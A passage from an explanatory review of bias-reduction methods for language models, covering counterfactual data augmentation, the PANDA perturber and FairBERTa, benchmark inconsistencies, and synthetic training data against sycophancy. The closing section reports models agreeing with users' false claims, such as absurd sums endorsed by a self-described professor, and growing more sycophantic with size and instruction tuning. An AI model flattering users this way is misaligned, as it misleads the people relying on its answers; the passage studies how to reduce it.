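Among the 25 untreated checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the coreference correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation comes from training the small coreference network, but most comes from pretraining. When each checkpoint's correlation was averaged over five coreference runs, the standard deviation between checkpoints was 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

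Sellam and colleagues confirmed this by training 25 more coreference networks on each of several checkpoints. The networks averaged 0.368 on one checkpoint and 0.571 on another. This difference of 0.203 is larger than the average effect of training for 50,000 steps on swapped text, although the two checkpoints differed only in their seeds. A researcher who compared one treated and one untreated model could therefore miss a real effect or find one that does not exist.

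In Webster's experiment, the coreference correlation was 0.12 lower in the model trained on swapped text than in the public model. If BERT Large varies as much as BERT Base, the difference between two independently trained models has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a drop of 0.12 could easily occur by chance. The ± figures in Webster's table don't include this variation. The retest supports Webster's conclusion that CDA weakens the coreference stereotype, but it did not cover the similarity task or the biographies.

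Pretraining seeds seem to matter most where ordinary training doesn't determine how a model behaves. Sellam's group also fine-tuned their models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, models with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for models with the same pretraining seed. On sentences where a common shortcut gives the wrong answer, the figures were 81.9% and 88.3%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points between seeds. Tests of stereotypes are similar because they also measure whether a model follows a cue that usually works.

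### Other treatments and other biases

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared five treatments for gender, racial and religious bias in BERT, two models of the same type (ALBERT and RoBERTa), and GPT-2.

For two of the treatments, CDA and dropout, each model was trained for 2,000 extra steps on Wikipedia text. SentenceDebias extends projection debiasing from words to sentences. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to detect gender in a model's vectors, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats the process. Self-Debias leaves the model as it is and changes only how it generates text. It tells the model that the following text discriminates against people, notes which words this makes more likely, and lowers their probability in the normal output.

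For religion, CDA exchanged words such as "church", "mosque" and "synagogue". For race, the list had only six sets of words, one of which was "Africa", "America" and "China". Swapping these words in an encyclopedia will often make a true sentence false.

The next table gives the same two StereoSet scores that Parihar and colleagues reported, before and after CDA. The ideal bias score is 50, and a higher language score is better.

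| Model | Gender bias | Racial bias | Religious bias | Language score, gender CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 → 59.6 | 57.0 → 56.7 | 59.7 → 58.4 | 84.2 → 83.1 |
| ALBERT | 59.9 → 55.9 | 57.5 → 53.2 | 60.3 → 58.7 | 89.8 → 77.1 |
| RoBERTa | 66.3 → 64.4 | 61.7 → 61.0 | 64.3 → 64.5 | 88.9 → 88.8 |
| GPT-2 | 62.7 → 64.0 | 58.9 → 57.3 | 63.3 → 63.6 | 91.0 → 90.4 |

Most of the changes are small. ALBERT's gender and racial bias fell by about four points, but it also became much worse at telling meaningful text from nonsense. A model that chose at random would get a perfect bias score of 50, so part of ALBERT's apparent improvement may come from its loss of language ability. Meade and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should always measure language ability alongside bias.

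GPT-2's gender bias increased consistently when Meade's group repeated the extra training with three seeds. Parihar's group later found a decrease after far longer training on news commentary. Meade's repetitions all started from the same public checkpoint, so they do not show how much the result depends on the original pretraining.

The benchmarks also gave conflicting results. Swapping religious words slightly raised GPT-2's religious bias on StereoSet but lowered it from 62.9 to 51.4 on CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so this apparently large improvement comes from 12 answers. A third benchmark, SEAT, tests whether a model's vectors for sentences about men or women lie closer to those for concepts such as career or family. GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on SEAT even before treatment, which led the researchers to doubt the test. After CDA, BERT's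 gender bias fell slightly on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs but rose on SEAT.

Meade and colleagues rate Self-Debias as the most effective treatment. It lowered the StereoSet bias scores of BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion, though it raised ALBERT's gender bias score from 59.9 to 61.5. Because it acts only when a model generates text, it cannot help with models fine-tuned to classify biographies or resolve pronouns. A treatment during pretraining would be most useful for these models.

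CDA raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 35.3, while SentenceDebias more than doubled it, to 65.5. BERT became slightly better at predicting text after CDA, probably because both the extra training and the test used Wikipedia. The damage mostly disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on a standard set of language tasks. BERT averaged 77.7 without treatment and 77.5 with CDA, while GPT-2 averaged 73.0 without treatment and 74.2 with CDA. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning restores whatever a task needs. If so, it could also restore a stereotype that helps with the task.

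Meade's group did not study how these biases affect people when the models are used. Like Zhao's group, they warn that a good score does not prove that a model is unbiased.

### From templates to natural text

Most of these tests use short, artificial sentences. Real text is more varied, but texts about men and women also differ in ways unrelated to a model's bias. *Counter-GAP* is meant to avoid both problems by using matched copies of passages from fiction. Each passage names two men and two women and contains a gendered pronoun that could refer to either of the two people of that gender.

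In one passage, Tom tries to talk to Julia, who prefers Herbert's company, and Maria later teases Tom about it. The researchers made a copy in which Tom and Herbert exchange names, and so do Julia and Maria. In two more copies, the men become women and the women become men. Three people marked the pronoun's referent in each version, and the researchers kept a passage only if the majority chose the same person in all four. This left 1,002 sets of four.

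One could measure bias as the difference in accuracy between male and female pronouns. But if a model fails on the male version of one passage and the female version of another, the two errors cancel out. The researchers instead counted how often a model was right about one version of a passage and wrong about another. Changing a name can cause this even if the gender stays the same, so they subtracted the rate for pairs of the same gender:

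inconsistency due to gender = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders

For BERT Base, the difference was 4.8 points (20.8% − 16.0%), so most of its inconsistency came from the choice of names rather than gender.

The researchers applied two forms of CDA to the OntoNotes data used for fine-tuning, not to the pretraining text. One replaced names with codes, as Zhao's group had done. The other swapped male and female names of similar frequency, following Hall Maudslay and colleagues. SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that learns to predict whole phrases.

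| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy gap (points) | Inconsistency due to gender (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Original | 3.6 | 4.8 | 61.3 |
| | CDA with codes | 1.9 | 2.3 | 65.2 |
| | CDA with names | 0.2 | 1.9 | 66.8 |
| BERT Large | Original | 0.5 | 2.3 | 72.4 |
| | CDA with codes | 3.0 | 1.8 | 73.0 |
| | CDA with names | 1.0 | 1.3 | 73.5 |
| SpanBERT Base | Original | 2.3 | 2.5 | 70.2 |
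| | CDA with codes | 5.1 | 2.5 | 69.5 |
| | CDA with names | 1.0 | 1.3 | 71.0 |
| SpanBERT Large | Original | 1.9 | 1.5 | 76.3 |
| | CDA with codes | 0.4 | 1.5 | 76.7 |
| | CDA with names | 0.7 | 0.2 | 77.9 |

Swapping names reduced the inconsistency in all four models and slightly raised their accuracy on these passages. Their F1 on OntoNotes fell by less than one point. Using codes helped less, perhaps because the fine-tuning data then contained no real names, while every test passage contained four. For BERT Large and SpanBERT Base, using codes even widened the accuracy gap.

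The test mainly measures whether a model tracks "she" through a story as well as it tracks "he". Unlike Winogender, it does not specifically target occupational stereotypes. It also somewhat favours name swapping, because its matched copies swap names and gendered words too.

On GAP, an earlier set of Wikipedia passages without matched copies, SpanBERT Large was 5.3 points more accurate for male pronouns than for female ones. On the original fiction passages alone, it was 3.2 points more accurate for female pronouns, but on all four versions of each passage, it was 1.9 points more accurate for male ones. The original passages about women were evidently easier for reasons other than gender.

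Webster's biographies have no matched copies either, so part of the 0.29 slope may reflect differences in what the biographies say about men and women, which swapping in pretraining would not remove. The unchanged slope is therefore weak evidence that CDA failed on real text, though it is no evidence that CDA succeeded.

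## A trained model that rewrites demographic terms

Most of the swaps described so far rely on word lists, which don't separate "white" describing a person from "white" describing a shirt. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rewrite a text so that it refers to a different demographic group. This model, which they call a perturber, can change a person's race or age as well as gender, and it can replace "he" with singular "they". They used it to rewrite a language model's pretraining corpus, and then fine-tuning and test data.

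### PANDA

Qian's group needed many passages paired with good rewrites to train the perturber, and no large collection existed. Over five months, 524 workers on Mechanical Turk produced 98,583 rewrites of passages from books, Wikipedia, film reviews and other research datasets. The group named the collection PANDA.

Three workers handled each passage in turn. The first marked the words that reveal someone's gender, race or age. The second assigned each word to a group, such as "woman" or "senior". The third received one marked word and a new group, and rewrote every reference to the person that word described while changing as little else as possible. Gender has three groups (man, woman and "non-binary/underspecified"), race has six, taken from the US Census, and age has five. Gender accounts for 70.0% of the rewrites, mainly because English pronouns are very common and reveal gender. Race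 accounts for 14.7% and age for 14.6%.

Workers were supposed to leave words like "surgeon" unchanged, because the purpose is to break the link between such words and a gender. Names count as demographic terms, although people of any race may share a name. When asked to change the race of a man called Malcolm to Black, some workers changed his name and others assumed he was already Black.

Four experts audited 300 of the pairs, with two checking each pair. At least one expert found an incomplete or incorrect rewrite in 25.7% of these pairs, most often because the worker had missed a pronoun in a long passage. Qian and colleagues also removed 43 pairs in which the rewrite had created a new slur or cast a historically oppressed group as the oppressor.

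### How the perturber works

The perturber is a fine-tuned version of BART, a 406-million-parameter model that reads one text and writes another. Its input is the word to change, the new demographic group, and then the passage. It learned to predict the human rewrite of that passage.

One test sentence was "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". The perturber turned the first "she" into "He" and the first "her" into "his", but kept the last "her", which refers to the friend. AugLy, a rule-based program, produced "him friends cheek". Qian and colleagues compared each system's output with human rewrites using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap between texts. The perturber scored 86.7, AugLy 80.6 and another rule-based program 72.3. All the scores are high because most words in a passage don't need to change.

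The algorithm rewrites a corpus one passage at a time. It finds the words in the passage that appear on a list of demographic terms, pairs each word with every group it could be changed to, and gives one random pair to the perturber. "The lady phoned her uncle" has three gendered words, each with two possible new groups, so there are six pairs. Drawing "her" and "man" produces "The gentleman phoned his uncle", and drawing "uncle" and "woman" produces "The lady phoned her aunt". The woman is twice as likely to change as the uncle because two of the three words refer to her.

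The rewritten passage replaces the original, so the corpus stays the same size. This makes the method a form of substitution, despite the word "augmentation" in the paper's title. Unlike counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which changes only half of the documents, this algorithm changes every passage that contains a listed word.

That could overcorrect. The invented corpus from earlier sections had 80 sentences about doctors with "he" and 20 with "she". If each sentence were a separate passage, the algorithm would produce about 10 sentences with "he", 40 with "she" and 50 with "they", making "he" the least common pronoun for a doctor instead of the most common. Webster's group had found that training on swapped sentences alone sometimes reversed a stereotype. The risk is smaller here because the passages in pretraining were 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They often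 mention several people, and the perturber changes only one of them.

### King Victor

One passage in PANDA, taken from a reading test, describes how Queen Victoria had to live with her mother until she married. Given "her" as the chosen word and "man" as the new group, the perturber changed "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor", "young woman" to "young man" and "she" to "he". It left Victor's mother and his future husband, Albert, unchanged because it had to change only one person.

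The rewritten passage works as a reading exercise because the answer to the question is still Lord Melbourne, but it is false as history. The name is wrong, and the passage now says that social convention required an unmarried young man to live with his mother, which the original said of a young woman. A model trained on many such passages may learn less about how societies treated women.

In 44.7% of the audited pairs, at least one expert found that the rewrite had changed a fact. Qian and colleagues accept this in research on bias, but advise against using the method for tasks such as detecting misinformation. They suggest that a future system could recognise well-known people and leave references to them unchanged. The method also weakens every association with a group, harmful or not, because Qian and colleagues did not want to decide which associations to keep.

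### FairBERTa and RoBERTa

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained on 160 GB of text. Qian's group rewrote this corpus with the perturber and trained FairBERTa, a model of the same design, on the result. They also trained versions of both models on a 16 GB subset of books and Wikipedia. For the 160 GB comparison, they used the public RoBERTa instead of training their own.

They tested the models on HolisticBias, the association tests WEAT and SEAT, and CrowS-Pairs. HolisticBias puts pairs of descriptions, such as two age groups, into the same template sentences. Its score is the percentage of pairs for which the model's likelihoods differ significantly. The score for WEAT and SEAT, which earlier sections described, is the percentage of tests that show a significant bias. Lower scores are better on HolisticBias and the association tests, while the ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

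| Benchmark | Group | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias | Gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| | Age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| | Race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Association tests | All | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| | Age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
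| | Race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

Gender scores improved in every comparison. On HolisticBias the improvement was 16.2 points with 16 GB of text and 4.9 points with 160 GB, but on the association tests it was greater with 160 GB, so it is unclear whether rewriting works less well on larger corpora. Each setting also had only one pretrained model, and Sellam's group had already shown how much such models can differ by chance.

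The results for race and age are mixed. With 160 GB of training data, FairBERTa did worse than RoBERTa on age in HolisticBias and on race in CrowS-Pairs. With 16 GB, its CrowS-Pairs score for age rose from almost ideal to 63.2, but CrowS-Pairs has only 87 examples about age, so this change comes from 11 answers. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder to rewrite because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

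HolisticBias may also favour the method. A model tends to assign higher probability to common words than to rare ones, so two descriptions can get different scores just because one is more frequent in the corpus. Rewriting makes rare demographic terms more frequent, which could improve the score without changing what the model associates with them.

FairBERTa did at least as well as RoBERTa on six tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. Both averaged 83.3 when trained on 16 GB of text, and with 160 GB FairBERTa averaged 84.7 and RoBERTa 84.3. But these tasks test skills such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. They don't test factual knowledge, such as who reigned in 1840, so they can't show whether passages like the one about King Victor damaged it.

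### The fairscore

Qian's group also fine-tuned models on rewritten versions of the GLUE tasks while keeping the original labels, which they call fairtuning. To measure the effect, they defined the fairscore. If *f* is a classifier, *X* is a set of test examples and *x̃* is the perturber's rewrite of *x*, then

fairscore = (number of *x* in *X* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x̃*)) / (number of *x* in *X*)

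*X* includes only examples with a demographic term. If a classifier changes its label for 10 out of 200 film reviews, its fairscore is 5%. A lower score is better, but a classifier that gives every review the same label would score 0%, so the fairscore means little without accuracy.

The table shows average fairscores over five tasks and average performance over six:

| Pretrained model | Fairscore, original data | Fairscore, rewritten data | GLUE, original data | GLUE, rewritten data |
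|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.75 | 4.08 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.25 | 3.39 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.66 | 3.23 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 3.57 | 3.19 | 84.7 | 84.1 |

Fairtuning, or fine-tuning on rewritten data, lowered the fairscore by 0.84 points on average and reduced performance by 0.4 to 0.9 points. At both sizes, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on rewritten data had a lower, and so better, fairscore than a FairBERTa model fine-tuned on the original data. With 160 GB of pretraining data, using rewritten data in both pretraining and fine-tuning was hardly better than using it in fine-tuning alone (3.19 against 3.23). Rewriting only the fine-tuning data also takes far less computation, since pretraining the larger FairBERTa took about three days on 256 graphics processors.

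Some single-task scores depend on very few examples. The film review scores are all multiples of 0.51, which implies about 196 reviews, so a drop from 2.04 to 1.02 is a difference of two reviews. The clearest improvement was in deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, a task with a much larger test set. All four models improved on it, and the public RoBERTa's fairscore fell from 7.60 to 3.22.

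A more basic objection is that the same perturber produced the training data and the test. Its rewrites also contain edits unrelated to any demographic group. In the passage about Victoria, it changed "sympathised" to "sympathized", and in another passage it added missing capital letters. Such edits could change a classifier's prediction, but a classifier trained on the perturber's output may have learned to ignore them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from training on the perturber's style of rewriting. Any way of expressing age that the perturber never rewrites will also be missing from both the training data and the test. The benchmarks in the previous table do not use the perturber, so they are better evidence that the method works, although their results are less consistent. Human rewrites of the test examples would provide a better test of fairtuning.

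A classifier should sometimes change its answer when the perturber rewrites an example. "John saw his aunt" does not imply "John saw his uncle", but if the perturber changes "aunt" to "uncle", the two sentences become identical and the correct label changes. An expert checked 125 rewritten examples and agreed with the original label for 116 of them. Five of the other nine came from the task of comparing two questions, where Qian and colleagues say sexually explicit content led to larger changes in meaning. They attribute the remaining disagreements mainly to errors in the source data. The nine disagreements make up about 7% of the sample, which is higher than any average fairscore in the table, so small differences between models could come from faulty labels.

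They also warn against using the fairscore for hate speech. Some definitions cover only attacks on minority groups, so an insult may stop being hate speech when its target changes. They cite a 2022 study in which training on altered examples made BERT more likely to flag harmless mentions of a group as hateful.

### Non-binary people

Swapping "he" and "she" does not improve how models handle singular "they", which the neural system in the Winogender tests often failed to link to anyone. *Transforming Dutch* (2024) found a similar problem in Dutch, testing a coreference system on sentences that differed only in their pronouns. The system's score for resolving pronouns fell by 12.5 points with the gender-neutral "hen" and by 30.9 points with "die". The second drop may be larger because "die" is also an everyday Dutch word for "that" and "who". In the system's training data, 79.1% of third-person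 pronouns were masculine.

Adding "they" to a word list doesn't work well, because the verb may have to change too. "He already is thinking about it" would become "They already is thinking about it". Other words can come between the pronoun and the verb, as "already" does here, so a simple rule will miss many cases. A trained model can learn to handle this. *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) describes an earlier rewriter that turns "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up" into "Their dream is to be a firefighter when they grow up". Its developers trained it without human-labelled data and assembled 500 sentence pairs to test it.

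PANDA treats "non-binary/underspecified" as a group alongside men and women, so the perturber adds many examples of "they" to a corpus, as the invented sentences about doctors show. But the label combines people who are non-binary with people whose gender the text doesn't state. Qian and colleagues give the example "every teacher loves their students", which could mean that the teachers are non-binary, that their genders differ, or that the writer considers gender irrelevant. They grouped these cases because English often doesn't distinguish them. A model may therefore learn to handle "they" without learning anything about non-binary people.

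It is also unclear how much non-binary people benefit from the method, because Qian's group report only one combined score for gender on each benchmark. Workers who identified as non-binary, or as both a woman and non-binary, wrote about 0.8% of the rewrites, though almost half came from workers who did not state their gender.

PANDA makes little use of neopronouns such as "xe", which some people prefer to "they". Neopronouns are so rare in ordinary text that a model has hardly any examples to learn from. *Tokenization Matters* (2023) supplies some by replacing between 10% and 50% of the pronouns "he" and "she" in 462,345 Wikipedia biographies with neopronouns, using parts of speech to choose the right form. The researchers didn't add copies, so each biography appears only once. This resembles CDS, except that they varied the proportion of pronouns replaced to find out how many examples a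 model needs.

Synthetic text can also keep grammar correction programs from marking singular "they" as a mistake. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) added sentences with singular "they" to the training data of such programs. Without enough correct examples, a program might change "they" to "he" or "she".

Much of the later work again covers only two genders. Parihar and colleagues and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* both acknowledge this as a limitation.

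### Counterfactuals written by language models

PANDA took hundreds of people several months to create. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* describes a way to train a similar model without human rewrites. The researchers started with ordinary swaps of words and names. One language model then flagged words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" in "Spinster of Science", and another replaced them. A classifier discarded texts that still seemed to be about the original gender. The researchers trained the new generator on the remaining pairs, using a second network to penalise outputs that kept the original gender.

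The generator could change names and words that were not on the list. In the sentence about a child called Mark, it changed the name to Helen as well as "he" to "she". The gap between men and women in predicting occupations was 0.043 with the generator, slightly smaller than the 0.045 with a list that included names. In detecting toxic comments, the generator's gap was larger, at 0.039 compared with 0.021. The swaps had to be corrected first, because the gaps rose to 0.097 and 0.820 when the generator was trained on uncorrected ones.

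A model that writes freely can also change details that a word list would leave unchanged. In one biography, the generator turned a woman's Bachelor of Nursing into a man's Master of Nursing. This avoided the absurd "Spinster" that a word list can substitute for "Bachelor", but it gave the man a higher degree. If a generator did this regularly, it would add a new bias.

Parihar and colleagues (2026) give a language model still more freedom. As an earlier section described, they had Llama 3 8B add context to sentences after swapping the gendered words. They then filtered the results by how uncertain the smaller model, the one they wanted to treat, was about the meaning. They generated several rewordings of a sentence and grouped those that mean the same. If *C* is the set of groups and p(*C*<sub>*j*</sub> | *x*) is the probability of group *j* given the sentence *x*, its semantic entropy is

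SE(*x*) ≈ −(1/|*C*|) × sum of log p(*C*<sub>*j*</sub> | *x*) over all groups

They removed the 30% of sentences with the highest values. This filter should catch confusing sentences, but it doesn't detect stereotypes. A sentence that is easy to understand will pass even if Llama 3 has added a remark about a female engineer's looks.

The added context made little difference to bias in practical tasks. After further fine-tuning on biographies, sentence similarity and inference, models trained with it performed about as well as those trained with plain counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), except that BERT did better with the added context on similarity.

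Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, show what can happen when generated text is not deliberately balanced. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then spent five rounds generating new biographies and training on them. In one version, it continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies, and in another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

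In the version with real openings, the gap in how well the model recognised men and women in the same profession rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and to 19.4 after five. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed from 42.1 to 42.0 in the first round but fell to 32.1 by the end, so bias increased before the loss of knowledge became obvious. Perplexity improved throughout, from 16.1 to 10.6, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so this may only mean that the generated biographies were easier to predict.

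The measures did not all show the same trend. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5, while MMLU dropped to 24.6, about the score expected from guessing. On CrowS-Pairs, the percentage of stereotyped choices showed no steady trend in either version, but the gap in likelihood between the paired sentences grew overall in both, from 2.93 to 4.05 with real openings and to 3.93 without them. The experiment used one very small model that learned from itself, so it is weak evidence about a larger model that writes counterfactuals for a smaller one. It is still a reason to check generated text for stereotypes before training on it.

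### Swapping against newer methods

Researchers still use CDA as a baseline for newer methods, and it does well on tests that resemble its training data. Its performance on other tests is harder to compare because recent studies often change the method or use inconsistent measurements.

Parihar and colleagues compare their method with several others on StereoSet, using a score that combines low bias with language ability. Self-Debias, which changes only how a model generates text, scored 68.5 on BERT and 73.2 on GPT-2, against 66.5 and 66.0 for CDA with added context. But the three other methods applied to GPT-2 all have language scores 10 to 14 points above the untreated model's in the same table. Debiasing is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the figures for those methods probably come from a different evaluation. Meade's group measured a language score of 91.0 for untreated GPT-2,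 compared with 77.5 for Parihar's group.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested somewhat larger models. Its method, BiasUnlearn, trains a model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and sentences that contradict the stereotype more likely. A third part of the loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model. If a bias reverses during training, BiasUnlearn swaps the two sets of sentences.

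Their version of CDA does not swap words. It trains the model on the StereoSet sentences that contradict a stereotype, because they wanted to treat several kinds of bias at once. They then tested the models on other StereoSet sentences and on CrowS-Pairs. The ideal score is 50 throughout:

| Model | Treatment | StereoSet, all | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
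| GPT-2 Large | None | 64.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 71.4 |
| | CDA variant | 52.6 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| | BiasUnlearn | 50.6 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 65.2 | 63.0 | 54.7 | 69.5 |
| | CDA variant | 47.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 | 71.4 |
| | BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 67.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 74.3 |
| | CDA variant | 55.2 | 40.1 | 55.4 | 51.4 |
| | BiasUnlearn | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

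The CDA variant came close to BiasUnlearn on StereoSet, but on CrowS-Pairs it barely helped GPT-2 Large or Mistral and reversed Llama's gender bias. Both methods were trained on StereoSet, so familiarity with the format cannot explain why BiasUnlearn did better on CrowS-Pairs. The CDA variant also raised the models' language scores on StereoSet by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models had overfitted that dataset.

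These results are evidence against training only on sentences that contradict stereotypes, but they do not test swapping as Lu's group defined it. In a closer test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, much as CDA pairs each original with its opposite. This reduced the bias less than BiasUnlearn did. Training the model to prefer the anti-stereotyped sentence in each pair reduced it more, but the score kept falling past 50 unless they stopped training at the right moment. Balanced data is therefore safer but less effective, at least on this test. Nobody in these studies tried swapping on a model with more than eight billion parameters, so its value for the leading models of 2026 is unknown.

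Liu's group also found that a developer may not have to debias each version of a model separately. They took the weight changes that BiasUnlearn had learned on the base models and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. The StereoSet score fell from 65.2 to 53.6 for Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 for Llama, with little effect on other tasks. Much of the bias in the instruction-tuned models therefore seems to come from pretraining and survive the later tuning.

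## Synthetic examples against sycophancy

The edits in earlier sections change a person's gender, race or age but keep the correct answer. Developers can vary a user's opinion in the same way. If a user asks a chatbot whether 1 + 1 = 956,446 and says he believes it, the chatbot should answer as it would have without the remark, but models often fail to do so. This tendency to agree with the user's stated view, whether or not it is right, is called sycophancy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on claims with known answers and randomly chosen user opinions. Their larger models then stopped agreeing with false sums, although it is unclear whether they would still have taken a user's correct opinion into account.

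### Measuring sycophancy

Wei's group tested Google's PaLM models and Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used three existing sets of questions without agreed answers, on politics, philosophy and language research. Each question followed a short biography that revealed the user's view. In one example, a conservative gun owner from Dallas asks how much white people benefit from advantages that Black people lack. The group measured how often the models' answers matched the user's view. Without the biographies, the models did not choose those answers much more often than others.

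Sycophancy increased with model size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased it by 26.0% in the smallest model, perhaps because the tuning data did not distinguish users' opinions from their instructions. Wei and colleagues also suggest that larger models may be better at working out which answer fits the biography.

A model could also treat such a question as a request to predict the user's answer. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, left these questions out of their tests because models often wrote in their reasoning that they were answering from the user's perspective.

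Wei's group therefore also tested the models on 2,500 false sums. They made each error obvious by multiplying the correct total of two numbers from 1 to 50 by a random factor between 100,000 and 1,000,000. When the user gave no opinion, every model except the smallest rejected nearly all the sums. But when the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree too.

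This is only one form of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes agreeing with a false claim, building on a false premise, giving misleading praise or reassurance, and changing position during a conversation. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement from praise, and examines both only on questions the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, because a model that doesn't know the answer could otherwise look sycophantic.

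### Attaching opinions at random

Wei's group made training examples from texts and their labels in 17 public datasets. Some datasets label film reviews as positive or negative, while others record whether two questions mean the same thing or what a news article is about. The researchers joined a text to its label with "is" to make a true claim and with "is not" to make a false one. They then added a random opinion from an invented user.

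Here is one complete example, divided into its parts:

| Part | Text | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Hello, my name is Daniel Acevedo. | Random, from 10,000 names |
| Job | I am a 69 year old professor at Stanford University | Random age from 30 to 90, random university from a list of ten |
| Degree | with a PhD in Linguistics from MIT. | Same subject every time, random university |
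| Opinion | I disagree with the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment. | "Agree" or "disagree" at random |
| Question | Do you agree or disagree with the following claim about the field of Linguistics? | Same every time |
| Claim | "This movie is great" is positive sentiment. | Random text, true or false at random |
| Choices | (A) Agree (B) Disagree | Random order |
| Start of reply | I believe the best answer is | Same every time |
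| Answer to learn | (A) | Determined by the dataset's label |

The professor in this example is wrong, but the users overall are right about half the time. In 100 examples, about 50 users agree with the claim, and about 25 of those claims are true. About 25 of the claims that the other 50 users disagree with are also true. The user's opinion therefore doesn't help the model predict the answer, just as a pronoun's gender doesn't help in a balanced corpus. Each claim needs only one opinion because the balance comes from the whole collection. In this respect, the method is more like the random substitution of documents that Hall Maudslay's group used than like adding a swapped copy of each text.

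### Removing claims the model cannot judge

Wei and colleagues reasoned that a model can learn to judge a claim independently of the user only if it has some ability to tell whether the claim is true. Otherwise, the correct answers are effectively random to it, and it may learn to agree or disagree at random.

They drew 100,000 examples, removed the user's introduction and opinion from each, and asked every model whether the remaining claim was true. Each model's training set kept only the examples that model got right. The filter could do little for the 8-billion-parameter model, because its answers were hardly better than guesses and most of its correct ones were luck.

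The researchers mixed five parts of this data with one part of ordinary instruction-tuning data and trained each model for 1,000 steps. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

### Results by model size

| Flan-PaLM model | Drop in answers matching the user's view | False sums that the user endorses, after training |
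|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8.8% | Always agreed |
| 62 billion | 4.7% | Almost always disagreed |
| 62 billion, with longer pretraining | 10.0% | Almost always disagreed |
| 540 billion | Between 4.7% and 8.8% | Almost always disagreed |

The result on sums is impressive because the training data contained no arithmetic. Sycophancy fell much less on questions of opinion. The drop was larger for questions about language research, whose format the training template roughly follows, than for those about politics and philosophy. After about 1,000 training steps, the models gradually became more sycophantic again on these opinion questions.

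To test the filter, Wei's group repeated the training on all but the largest model with the unknown claims left in. The ordinary 62-billion-parameter model then behaved erratically on the sums, but it was almost perfect with full filtering. The version with longer pretraining also did best with full filtering. The smallest model agreed with the false sums either way.

The researchers attribute this to the small model's inability to judge the claims. The wording of the training claims suggests a more specific explanation, which is that true claims always use "is" and false ones "is not", so a model can get every training answer right by checking for "not". False sums such as 1 + 1 = 956,446 contain no "not", so a model relying on this shortcut would agree with all of them, as the smallest model did. The filter may discourage the shortcut in larger models, because they can already answer the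 remaining examples from what they know. Including false claims without "not", such as "'this movie is great' is negative sentiment", would have tested this.

The training did little harm to the models' other abilities. Scores on two broad sets of knowledge and reasoning tests changed by −1.6% to +0.6%, less than they changed after equally long additional training with ordinary instruction tuning.

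### Training a model on its own answers

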